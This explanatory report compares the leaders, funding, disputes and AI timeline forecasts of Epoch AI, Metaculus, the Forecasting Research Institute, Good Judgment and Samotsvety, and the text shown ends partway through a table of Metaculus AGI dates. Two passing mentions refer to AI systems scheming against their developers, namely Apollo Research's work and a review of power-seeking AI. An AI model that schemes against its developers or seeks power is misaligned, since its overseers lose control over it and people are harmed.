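# Leaders of Epoch AI, Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute, Good Judgment and Samotsvety compared

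## Who leads the five groups, and what each group does

AI forecasting means putting probabilities and dates on future developments in artificial intelligence, precisely enough that someone can check them later. Epoch AI, Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), Good Judgment and Samotsvety produce many of the numbers that governments, journalists and AI companies quote about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. All five give figures, which most commentators don't, but they use different methods and are different kinds of organisation.

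Epoch AI is a research nonprofit. According to its *Making sense of AI*, its staff keep databases of AI models, chips and data centres, test new models, and use the data to forecast AI's effects. Metaculus is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose, and runs a website where anyone can answer forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), another research nonprofit, recruits panels of experts and skilled forecasters and studies how to get better answers from them. Good Judgment is a company that sells forecasts and training. Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with no chief executive.

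| Group | Type | Who leads it | Since | Background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Nonprofit | Jaime Sevilla, co-founder and CEO | 2022, at first as director | Mathematics, computer engineering, paused AI PhD |
| Metaculus | Public benefit corporation | Deger Turan, CEO | April 2024 | Public-opinion analytics, AI nonprofit |
| FRI | Nonprofit | Josh Rosenberg, with Philip Tetlock as chief scientist and Ezra Karger as research director | All three on the founding team, 2022 | Charity evaluation (Rosenberg), psychology (Tetlock), economics (Karger) |
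| Good Judgment | Company | Warren Hatch, CEO | October 2019 | Wall Street, then forecasting |
| Samotsvety | Informal team | Nobody; Nuño Sempere, Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland started it | Competing since 2020 | Forecasting competitions and research |

### The IARPA tournament

Good Judgment and FRI both grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, which also gave the field much of its vocabulary. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) traces that research to the 1980s, when Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed so fundamentally about how the cold war was going that it was unclear what made them experts. Expertise is hard to judge partly because experts rarely say anything that can be checked. At a June 2026 panel, Tetlock pointed out that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%, and that a high-status forecaster has little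 to gain from naming a number (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

In 2011 the US intelligence community's research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), began paying teams to forecast more accurately. The programme, described in *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, sought new ways to draw out, weight and combine the judgments of many analysts. IARPA ran it as a competition between five teams (AI Impacts, a research group, counts six), and over four years thousands of members of the public answered about 500 questions. Entrepreneur's *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters Who Have Turned Future-Gazing Into a Science* (2021) gives two of them: whether North Korea would launch a new multistage missile before May 10, 2014, and whether Robert Mugabe would cease to be president of Zimbabwe by September 30, 2011. IARPA eliminated teams that missed its accuracy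 benchmarks, and after two years only the Good Judgment Project was left. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led it at the University of Pennsylvania.

Questions like these need a resolution, which is the ruling, under criteria fixed in advance, on how the question turned out. (Tetlock also uses "resolution" for a quality of good forecasters, the knack of giving high probabilities to what happens and low ones to what doesn't. Forecasting sites mean the ruling.) Once a question has resolved, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score: the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. Mugabe was still president on the deadline, so the outcome was 0:

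- A forecaster who had given a 10% chance of his leaving scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01.
- A forecaster who had given 60% scores (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36.

Answering 50% to every question always gives a score of 0.25, so a forecaster who does worse than that over many questions would have done better to answer 50% each time.

Tetlock and Mellers used the scores to pick the top 2% of their forecasters, and in 2012 they put them into five teams of twelve. These were the superforecasters, a term for people chosen for top accuracy in past tournaments and now a trademark of Good Judgment Inc. If they had only been lucky, their results would probably have been ordinary the following year, but Good Judgment's *Superforecasters smashed all accuracy records in their first-ever competition* reports that the elite teams went on to beat every other competitor. That is the company's account of its own success, but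 the agency that paid for the research reached a compatible conclusion. When it released the data, which included millions of forecasts, IARPA (2017) singled out the finding that an average of the historically most accurate forecasters beats individual forecasters.

In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) credit not only selection but also training against common errors of judgment, incentives for careful thinking in teams, and better formulas for combining the answers. This evidence has an important limit for AI. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* lists past performance in the same broad domain as the top factor, well ahead of general reasoning habits, and the tournament's domain was geopolitics over a span of months to a year. Warren Hatch, Good Judgment's chief executive, told Aviva Investors that the approach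 works on horizons of up to one or two years and that the view becomes less clear beyond that. A superforecaster's probability for an AI breakthrough in 2040 may still be a good forecast, but the tournament results don't show that it is, because both the subject and the time span are different.

### Epoch AI

Jaime Sevilla came to forecasting differently, through data on machine learning. Sevilla's *cv* lists a five-year double degree in mathematics and computer engineering from the Complutense University of Madrid, completed in 2019, and an internship applying deep learning to gamma-ray astronomy. In 2020 Sevilla began a PhD at the University of Aberdeen on how to explain the output of Bayesian networks, which are statistical models of how variables depend on one another.

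Epoch began as a side project during Sevilla's PhD. Henshall (2024) reports in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* that Sevilla was stuck at home during the pandemic when he realised that nobody was systematically tracking trends in machine learning. He and Pablo Villalobos, who had once heard him give a school talk about AI, spent their spare time going through hundreds of papers and recording how much computing power and data each important model had used. Sevilla then paused his PhD and called for volunteers. The group published its findings in early 2022. The paper did well, donors came forward, and the volunteers founded Epoch that April. Sevilla says he is following the example of William Nordhaus, the economist who made the study of climate change quantitative.

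Epoch had 13 employees in mid-2024 and 21 full-time staff by the time it published its report on 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026). Until early 2025 it operated under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that takes legal and financial responsibility for a younger project. It is now an independent US nonprofit with a board of four: Sevilla, the head of operations María de la Lama, and the AI researchers Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra. Sevilla was still signing as director in June 2025 but is now chief executive, according to Epoch AI's staff page, *Jaime Sevilla*.

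Sevilla says that Epoch takes no side on AI policy, or on whether faster AI progress is good. This is more believable because departing staff went in nearly opposite directions. According to Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), co-founder Marius Hobbhahn left to start Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, while co-founder Tamay Besiroglu and three other employees left to start Mechanize, which makes data for automating people's jobs.

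### Metaculus

A group of scientists started Metaculus in 2015. Its main product is the community prediction, which combines the forecasts of all users who answered a question. The big difference from the superforecaster approach is that users don't have to qualify. In the autumn 2026 season of its forecasting cup, Metaculus (2026) publicly tested the community prediction against a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras, and promised to add $2,500 to the $5,000 prize pool if the community prediction beat him.

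Gaia Dempsey, who led Metaculus through its first big expansion, had earlier co-founded DAQRI, an augmented reality firm. According to Foresight Institute's profile *Gaia Dempsey*, she opened DAQRI's first European office, in Dublin, and oversaw the launch of its "smart helmet" for professional users. The Org, a directory of company staff, also lists a research consultancy called 7th Future and a fellowship at Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation. She joined Metaculus in 2019, according to the podcast Global Guessing. She spent more than a year there as an adviser and the driving force behind its pandemic forecasting project before becoming chief executive. The founders stayed closely involved, one of them as board president.

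Metaculus became a public benefit corporation in September 2022 (Metaculus, 2022). Its charter commits it to helping the forecasting community grow, informing the decisions of people serving the public good, and widening public access to forecasts, with a yearly report on each. By then users had made more than a million predictions on over 6,000 questions. Dempsey also narrowed the company's focus to biosecurity, nuclear security, climate change and AI, and set up a dedicated AI forecasting team under Lawrence Phillips, until then a machine learning engineer at the company. The AI team is probably the most important of these changes for anyone who quotes Metaculus on AI, because an open crowd can only answer the questions that someone writes, and AI questions are hard to write well.

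Deger Turan became chief executive of Metaculus in April 2024, having worked on public opinion rather than forecasting tournaments. The Federation of American Scientists' profile *Vehbi Deger Turan* describes Cerebra Technologies, which Turan founded, as forecasting shifts in opinion and demand among 300 million people for governments, hedge funds and retailers. Turan then became the first president and chief executive of the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit, where Turan developed Talk to the City, a tool that helps under-resourced communities convey their views to officials. Within two months of joining Metaculus, Turan (2024) announced that the company would make its software open source so that forecasters could propose and build changes to the site.

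### FRI and Good Judgment

Tetlock and Mellers co-founded Good Judgment Inc, which Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* describes as a spin-off from the tournament project. The company sells forecasting services based on the tournament's findings. Tetlock is also chief scientist of FRI, which works on questions the tournament left open.

In its founding announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) called the earlier research a proof of concept, done under conditions chosen to give the cleanest possible evidence. It said new methods were needed for low-probability events, questions about the distant future and subjects too complex for a single forecast. One proposal is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. Researchers can use it when a question will not resolve for fifty years and they cannot wait to reward accuracy.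 The method gives forecasters a reason to think hard now, but it cannot show that either group is correct. FRI also does practical work, including helping organisations find the disagreements that affect a decision.

Josh Rosenberg, who leads FRI, was on its founding team with Tetlock and Ezra Karger. Before that, he spent nearly a decade at GiveWell, a nonprofit that searches for the charities that do the most good per dollar. Karger, the research director, is an economist who has also worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. At the June 2026 panel, he argued that researchers should start with the questions policymakers care about instead of with the academic literature.

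Karger also runs ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of AI systems with human superforecasters. Tetlock advises the project. In July 2026, FRI announced that AI agents had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). That September, Metaculus's own comparison still put its professional forecasters narrowly ahead (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). By November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on standard questions, and contrasted them with hired teams of superforecasters, which cost thousands of dollars and take weeks.

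Good Judgment sells a monitoring tool called FutureFirst, custom forecasts and training. Warren Hatch, previously its president, has run the company since October 1, 2019. He came from Wall Street, had studied international politics and history, and became a superforecaster as a volunteer in the tournament project. Good Judgment (2019) quoted Tetlock on the value of that combination when it announced the appointment. Hatch was still chief executive in March 2026, when the company's team page, *Diverse Experience. One Focus*, listed him at the head of its management.

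According to Hatch, people in the tournament did markedly worse alone than in teams or prediction markets, where traders buy and sell positions on an outcome. Markets tend to do better when a question is within weeks of resolving. Teams do better most of the rest of the time, because teammates have a reason to share information while traders have a reason to hide it. Good Judgment keeps team members anonymous to one another so that nobody defers to the most senior person. It doesn't require them to agree, and it uses the median, or middle, answer, which one wild guess can hardly change.

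### Samotsvety

Samotsvety grew out of forecasting competitions. Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland were its main founders, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The three entered CSET-Foretell, a forecasting contest run by a Georgetown University research centre and later renamed INFER. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* records first place in 2020 and 2021. It lists sixteen forecasters and marks eight of them as Good Judgment superforecasters, none of whom is a main founder.

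They have the scores all the same. On Good Judgment Open, the company's free public site, Yagudin's Brier score was 0.185 against a median of 0.275 for other users, Sempere's 0.206 against 0.29 and Lifland's 0.23 against 0.301. (The site adds together the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", so its scores run twice as high as in the Mugabe example.)

The membership list also shows connections between the groups. Juan Cambeiro was simultaneously a Samotsvety member, a superforecaster and an analyst for Metaculus. Molly Hickman, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Molly Hickman*, has worked at both FRI and Metaculus and forecasts with Samotsvety. In January 2023, Samotsvety updated its estimate of when advanced AI would arrive because Epoch had asked for one to include in a literature review. Agreement about AI between two of the five groups is therefore weaker evidence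 than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

Samotsvety still invites consulting requests, but the newest post on its site dates from October 22, 2024. In that post, seven members estimated the chances of various catastrophes killing more than a million people in a single year of the following decade. The founders have turned to other work. Yagudin was running Arb Research when the team last updated his entry in May 2023. According to Longterm Wiki's *Nuño Sempere*, Sempere was a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, then an independent consultant, and is now founder and director of Sentinel, which watches for early signs of global catastrophes. By January 2026, Lifland had joined the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of advanced AI, as a researcher.

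## Who pays for the forecasts

The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has paid for a large part of the work of three of the five groups. It has given Epoch AI, FRI and Metaculus a total of about $77.6 million. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

Coefficient, which tries to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and engineered pathogens, also uses forecasts. Its staff often put probabilities on how their own grants will turn out. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* describes the $5.5 million Metaculus received in May 2022 as a way to provide better planning tools to Open Philanthropy, its grantees and many others.

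| Group | Coefficient Giving's awards | Period | Other known sources of money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | $47.8 million | 2022–2026 | Other donors, contracts, investments |
| FRI | $17.8 million | 2022–2025 | Small investment income |
| Metaculus | $11.9 million | 2019–2025 | Effective Altruism Funds |
| Good Judgment | $0.5 million, all contracts | 2020–2023 | Sales of forecasts and training |
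| Samotsvety | None listed to the team itself | | Consulting |

### Epoch's donors and clients

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nine Coefficient grants from June 2022 to October 2026, adding up to $47,845,707. The latest, $22,732,096 for general support, makes up almost half of that. All the other listed donations with a stated amount come to about $2.2 million, so Coefficient supplied roughly 96% of the donated money. (The list starts at $70,000, and it gives no figure for Schmidt Sciences, which supported a pilot set of open mathematics problems.)

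The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the largest of the other donors, giving $646,000 in two grants in 2026. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave $600,000 and Likith Govindaiah $400,000. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave $200,000 to try out a new benchmark, a standard test for AI models. Sentinel Bio paid $165,000 for work on biological AI models, and Girish Sastry and Carl Shulman gave $100,000 each.

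Epoch also works for companies whose progress it measures. It has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, run a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic, and built and later audited a mathematics benchmark for OpenAI. Other clients and partners include the EU AI Office, the British science ministry, the electric power research institute EPRI and two investment firms, Bridgewater and Sequoia. Epoch says it charges at least as much as industry consultants would, spends any profit on its mission, and considers whether it will have full editorial independence before taking on a partner. It doesn't publish the amounts it charges, so the 96% figure describes its donations, not its whole income.

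Epoch invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that the gains would come in scenarios where its work matters most. That is a sensible hedge, but it also means that Epoch profits when investors, who read its work, come to expect faster AI progress. How much this matters depends on the size of the holding, for which Epoch gives no figure.

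Epoch also has personal ties to its main funder, Open Philanthropy, which provides nearly all the donations it receives. Two of Epoch's four directors, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, have worked for Open Philanthropy, where both wrote long reports on the future course of AI. They are the board's only outside members, since the other two directors are Epoch's own managers. This doesn't show that either Cotra or Davidson had a say in a grant to Epoch.

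### Grants to FRI and Metaculus

FRI's money came mainly from two Open Philanthropy grants. The first, recommended in December 2022, was $6,305,675 over three years for a new forecasting platform and tests of different techniques. The second, in February 2025, was $10,080,000 over three years, with more emphasis on estimating existential risks and spotting early warning signs. FRI held $5.1 million in assets in 2024, according to Grantable, a site that compiles US tax filings.

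Five smaller awards bring FRI's total to $17.8 million. The biggest of these, $1,071,000 over two years, pays for a panel of AI experts who forecast AI's abilities, adoption and economic effects. Open Philanthropy took this money, and $100,000 for a test of how well language models forecast, from its budget for risks from advanced AI rather than its forecasting budget. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Forecasting"* also records $275,000 to the University of Pennsylvania in October 2021, before FRI existed, for Tetlock's planning of a forecasting tournament.

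Open Philanthropy lists five awards to Metaculus, totaling $11,882,400. Three paid for developing the platform: $5.5 million in 2022, $3 million in 2023 and $2.75 million in 2024. The other two were $100,000 for an early AI forecasting tournament and $532,400, again from the AI risk budget, for tournaments between language models and people. The EA Forum lists one other donor, Effective Altruism Funds, which had given Metaculus over $300,000 by August 2022.

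### Good Judgment and Samotsvety

Good Judgment earns its money from customers, including Open Philanthropy, which lists three contracts with the company worth $456,500 in total. In March 2020 Open Philanthropy paid $75,500 for more public forecasts about COVID-19, which the company combined daily from superforecasters' answers. In February 2023 it paid $150,000 for forecasts about bird flu. It paid the most, $231,000, for a review of the risk from power-seeking AI, meaning AI systems that try to gain control at people's expense. That review is one of the company's main contributions to the AI risk debate, and Open Philanthropy also funded FRI's contributions.

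Good Judgment is a private company and doesn't have to publish its sales, so it isn't possible to say what share of its income came from these contracts. They were far too small and irregular to have kept the company going, though. Commercial income makes Good Judgment somewhat less dependent on philanthropy, but it also gives the company a reason to advertise how good its superforecasters' judgment is. Open Philanthropy had also given Tetlock an early grant, separate from the company, for research he described as a public good.

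Samotsvety has no office or payroll. Besides consulting, its members have raised money for their own projects. Sempere's forecasting newsletter, for example, had a related grant that was not up for renewal in 2026. Open Philanthropy also helped fund INFER, the successor to the contest where the team became known.

### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Forecasting was an official focus area at the grantmaker for only about two years. *New Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024) announced the focus area, which had a team of two, in February 2024. Before then, the AI governance team handled forecasting grants.

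The programme's last big project was Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI tools that help people forecast and reason, which offered $8–10 million for proposals received by February 6, 2026. On February 25, Coefficient announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund became inactive on March 30. Coefficient still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Forecasting is therefore partly funded as a branch of AI work again, as it was before 2024.

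Coefficient gives no reason for the closure. It predicted in its call for proposals that AI forecasters would soon match or beat top superforecasters, which would make human forecasting platforms less valuable, but it doesn't link that prediction to the closure.

Epoch's support grew in the same year. It received $2.74 million in March for a public tracker of data centres, $600,000 in July for computing, and the $22.7 million in October. Coefficient doesn't explain this contrast either. It most likely treats Epoch as AI research rather than forecasting, which would explain why closing the fund didn't affect Epoch's budget. Epoch's absence from Good Ventures' list of forecasting grants up to February 2025 fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence because the list also omits two of the large Metaculus grants. The size of the October grant may also be misleading, because Epoch doesn't state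 how many years it covers. If it covers three, as FRI's grants do, it comes to about $7.6 million a year, slightly less than the $8.5 million Epoch received in April 2025.

### The argument over what the money achieved

Marcus Abramovitch welcomed the closure and argued in 2026 that the effective altruism movement should stop funding forecasting. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year and had made a five-figure sum on Polymarket, a real-money market, so he stood to gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

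Abramovitch estimated that the movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. After that much spending, he wrote, someone should be able to point to decisions that forecasts improved. Other causes that the same donors support have demonstrable results, such as hens out of cages and lives saved from malaria. Some donors defend speculative grants by arguing that a few great successes will make up for the failures, but Abramovitch answered that this only works if they stop funding the failures. He also thought the money had gone to the wrong things. If forecasts were valuable in themselves, he argued, donors would be paying teams to answer important questions, but they kept paying for platforms and tools instead. He attributed the spending to forecasting being fun and having become part of the movement's culture.

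Abramovitch didn't itemise his $100 million figure, so it is hard to check. Coefficient's awards to Metaculus, FRI and Good Judgment come to about $30 million. The $8 million it gave in 2021 to ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory, for forecasting platforms brings the total to about $38 million. The rest would have to come from other donors and the smaller projects he mentions, or from counting Epoch, which he doesn't name. His argument doesn't depend on the exact total, however, because $38 million is also enough to expect results from.

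Rosenberg replied as FRI's chief executive and acknowledged that this gave him a conflict of interest. He shared many of the concerns but said much of the benefit was confidential. FRI had informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, advised senior US national security officials, and contributed to research at American and British agencies. Most of its safeguards work with AI companies and governments concerned biological and cyber risks. He pointed to citations in the *International AI Safety Report* and in major newspapers as public evidence. He also argued that FRI should be compared with think tanks and data projects such as Our World in Data, whose effects are just as diffuse, rather than with charities that can count lives saved.

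Rosenberg's most specific public example of forecasts affecting a decision was a call for proposals for better AI benchmarks. Participants in FRI's 2022 tournament had predicted that AI would soon master most existing benchmarks, and their disagreements about AI's effects did not depend on those benchmarks. Rosenberg said he had been told that this helped to inspire the call, and the public write-up cites the tournament. The forecasts did affect a decision here, but the decision-maker was Coefficient, FRI's main funder, which was already inclined to listen. Open Philanthropy also paid for FRI's $100,000 language-model project through a call for AI benchmarks, possibly the same one.

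Critics answered that saying a forecast informed a policy isn't enough, because outsiders can't tell whether the policy changed or whether the change was for the better. One critic doubted that influencing AI companies' safety policies was worth much, given how weak those policies are. Rosenberg largely accepted the point about evidence. He said FRI had shown its funders the details and let them judge, and that he hoped to publish more cases later. This is a reasonable way to handle confidential work, but it leaves the public relying on the judgment of the funders who chose to spend the money.

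A software entrepreneur whose companies have run forecasting projects for more than 150 organisations gave a different explanation. He wrote that the clients who cancelled did so because too few employees took part or because managers ignored forecasts that didn't suit them, and that none cancelled because the forecasts were inaccurate. If he is right, the benefits are hard to find, as Abramovitch says, but more accurate forecasts would not have produced them. Coefficient recognised part of this problem in its last call for proposals. It asked for forecasts that would make clear what people should do, and noted that a rise in a candidate's chances from 45% to 60% gives most people no clear reason to act differently.

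### FrontierMath and Mechanize

Epoch's independence came into question over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI that it built in 2024. OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark and owned most of the questions, but Epoch made this public only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on it. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

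Sevilla admitted in June 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake by telling only the contributors who asked, and that OpenAI's access to the problems, which no other AI company had, reduced confidence in its models' results. Epoch promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, offer AI companies equal access, tell every contributor about the funding, and name the funders at release. These promises address the complaint fairly well, although they came after the damage and don't change OpenAI's ownership of the original questions. Epoch has continued to work with OpenAI, but this work is now public. Its 2026 client list includes OpenAI for an audit of the FrontierMath data and for software that checks answers to open problems.

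The second dispute arose in 2025, when Epoch researchers Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left to found the automation company Mechanize. Sevilla counted four departures in all. To people who had valued Epoch as a contribution to AI safety, it looked as though a charity had trained the founders of a company that would speed AI up. Epoch believes that people who know more about AI will make better decisions on average, but one critic objected that some of the best-informed people in the field had just made a terrible one. That objection assumes that automating work quickly is bad, which the founders dispute, and a few people's decisions are weak evidence about an average.

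Sevilla answered that Epoch is not a company incubator, that it employs people with very different beliefs about AI, and that it is natural for some of them to leave and act on those beliefs. Epoch may negotiate a fair price with departing staff who want to make money from work they did there.

Both answers rest on Epoch's policy of neutrality. Epoch doesn't lobby or recommend policies, but it will describe a policy's effects, such as how many developers a regulation would cover if it applied above a certain amount of training compute. It accepts that some of its projects may speed up AI and others slow it down, and says it chooses them because they improve public understanding. Someone who thinks faster AI is dangerous can fairly object that a benchmark built for OpenAI has the same effect on AI progress whatever Epoch's reasons for building it. That objection gives no reason to doubt Epoch's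 numbers.

### Whether payments have changed any forecasts

There is no public evidence that a payment changed a forecast by any of the five groups. Such evidence might be a probability that moved after a grant when nothing else had happened, or a result withheld because a donor would dislike it. The grants and contracts are well documented, but they show only that funders had the opportunity to influence the groups.

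Funders do influence which questions get forecast. Coefficient paid for the AI expert panel, the bird flu forecasts and the review of power-seeking AI, and some of these forecasts would probably not exist without its money. Even if a group answers every funded question honestly, the public can still get a lopsided picture because nobody paid for forecasts on other questions.

Money can also affect what forecasters say about their funders. In *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, Sempere (2026) wrote that he felt a bit freer to discuss Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants now that the grant related to his newsletter was ending. Few people in the field have been so frank about this, though his remark was about criticizing a donor rather than about the forecasts themselves.

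In at least one case, however, Open Philanthropy rewarded work whose result was inconvenient for a grantmaker that spends heavily on AI risk. It gave FRI a $75,000 prize for the write-up of its 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters thought AI was much less likely to wipe out humanity than many AI safety researchers do.

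## Forecasts from trend data and from an open crowd: Epoch AI and Metaculus

Epoch AI's researchers measure an input to AI, usually training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model), and project its past growth forward. Then they judge what a model trained with the projected amount of compute could do. Metaculus bases its forecasts on its users' own estimates.

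### From a trend line to a forecast

In a September 2025 podcast from Epoch AI, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman, its head of data and trends, applied the method to the next fifteen years. The compute in the largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year. They expected a run of 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade, about 1,000 times larger than the runs of 2025. If compute grows by a factor g each year, that takes ln 1,000 / ln g years:

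- At fivefold growth it takes 4.3 years, until about the start of 2030.
- At threefold growth it takes 6.3 years, until about the start of 2032.
- At 2.5-fold growth it takes 7.5 years, until the spring of 2033.

The difference matters because the discussion itself included reasons to expect slower growth. Part of the fivefold rate came from training runs that lasted longer each year. That can't go on for long, because a company that waits can train on better chips with better algorithms, and it needs time to turn the finished model into a product. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would be about 2.5-fold to threefold. For the 2030 forecast to hold, companies would have to make up the shortfall, for example by using a whole computing cluster for one run instead of part of it. One speaker thought companies could do this but probably wouldn't.

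Later data fit the slower rates. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. These figures cover all new AI chips, not the largest training run, so they are only indirect evidence about the 10²⁹ date.

Forecasting abilities takes more judgment than forecasting compute. Sevilla and Edelman reasoned that since GPT-4 was a large jump from GPT-2 and used roughly 10,000 times as much compute, another factor of 1,000 should also bring a large jump. They expected that in 2030 AI could write nearly all code and reliably do simple computer tasks, though they disagreed about whether engineers would still review the code. They also expected AI companies to earn several hundred billion dollars a year, and thought US economic growth might rise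 from 2% to 4%.

One of them said it would not be that surprising if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, within five years. An AI-assisted proof came fourteen months later, in November 2026. The remark had no probability attached, so nobody can score it. The pair more firmly expected AI to solve one famous problem in mathematics or physics by the end of the decade with some human guidance, and that happened more than three years early. On a smaller scale, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's own index of model abilities in November 2026, above the trend for earlier reasoning models, according to Bogaart and colleagues. So abilities have grown faster than forecast, at least in mathematics, while computing capacity has grown at the slow end of the range. That suggests the weak point was the judgment about what AI could do with a given amount of compute,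 rather than the trend line.

### The forecasts for 2035 and 2040

The transcript mostly doesn't identify the speakers, so a view that only one of the two held can't safely be attributed to Sevilla. Asked when AI would do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as a person, one speaker gave 2035, with a 90% range from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. The other gave 2034, assuming that the remaining tasks would need about 100 times more compute than the largest training run of 2030. That increase is half the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, measured in powers of ten.

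Together they described a world economy growing at 10% a year or more by 2035. Growth faster than that would need robots, since only about 30% of American working time goes on tasks that people could do remotely. They imagined companies spending up to $10 trillion on 100 million robots over about three years. They said AI could replace nearly all human labour by 2040, at which point their forecasting breaks down. They were most unsure about how fast companies could build robots, how much extra research effort would speed up technology, and how large the effects of AI far more intelligent than people would be.

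These dates describe the single most likely story, not a median forecast. One speaker put the median for the whole story perhaps a decade later, because there were more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up. Edelman's rule of thumb for investment also suggests later dates. The first tenfold expansion of AI infrastructure takes one year, the second takes two, the third takes three and so on. Counting from 2025, a thousandfold expansion would take until 2031, and another hundredfold until 2040. Better chips would shorten this, and Edelman called the numbers very approximate, but they are hard to reconcile with 2034.

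Sevilla and Edelman presented the story as their own best guess and warned that colleagues might disagree. They gave no probability of an AI catastrophe. The harms they discussed at length were unemployment and falling wages for skilled workers, which they expected to become a dominant election issue. Sevilla had been less specific in 2024, when he told Henshall that people should take seriously the possibility of drastic changes "in the coming decades".

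### Disagreement among Epoch's researchers

Epoch has never had a single timeline for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Henshall reported in 2024 that an Epoch model gave a 50% chance of such AI by 2033. Staff members' own guesses ranged from a decade to a century. The model's date is at the very early end of that range, so most of Epoch's staff evidently didn't simply accept its output.

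Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who have since left to start Mechanize, compared their forecasts on another podcast from Epoch AI in 2025. Erdil asked when economic growth, in the US or perhaps worldwide, would exceed 5% for a couple of years in a row. His median was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15 years. Barnett put growth of 30% a year at least 20 years away, because he was only 70–80% sure that AI as good as people at everything would cause it.

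Both thought AI would change the economy mainly by doing ordinary work, not by making brilliant discoveries. Erdil was cautious because models had gone from hopeless to excellent at mathematics in five years but had improved much less at carrying out a simple plan and adapting it when something went wrong. Mathematicians are a tiny part of the economy, and he thought research had hundreds of other bottlenecks. On that reasoning, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be of little help in predicting when growth will pass 5%.

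Erdil has still shortened his forecasts. In 2023 he thought AI that could do any remote job was 40 years away. By the 2025 podcast he had cut this to 30, partly because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as his median for full automation. This is not directly comparable with his forecast of 35 years for 5% growth, but it is closer to the question about remote jobs. If full automation includes at least all remote work, his date for remote work moved about 15 years earlier in a year and a half.

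### Metaculus's two AGI questions

On Metaculus, the community prediction for a yes-or-no question is the median of users' latest forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. For a question about a date, each user spreads probability over future years. The site combines these forecasts, again giving more weight to recent ones, and shows the median date with a range that covers the middle half of the combined forecast.

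Two long-running questions supply most of the "Metaculus dates" for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Both require a single system to meet every criterion in its column:

| Criterion | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell machine from person, at the level of the text-only Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
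| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | At least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam |
| Technical skill | Beat 75% of students on SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% on the interview-level problems of APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt |
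| Learning or physical skill | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after under 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, given suitable robot hardware |

Metaculus's question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* opened in January 2020. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported its biggest recorded jump, from a median of October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. The median then moved later, to December 11, 2026 in December 2024 and June 23, 2028 by June 2026. In the second half of 2026 it was September 3, 2027, which appears to be the current figure.

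The general question, which opened in August 2020, has moved back and forth. The rows below start with Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised* as it stood in December 2024:

| Copy of the question | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus, December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 | 1,437 |
| Metaculus, February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 1,499 |
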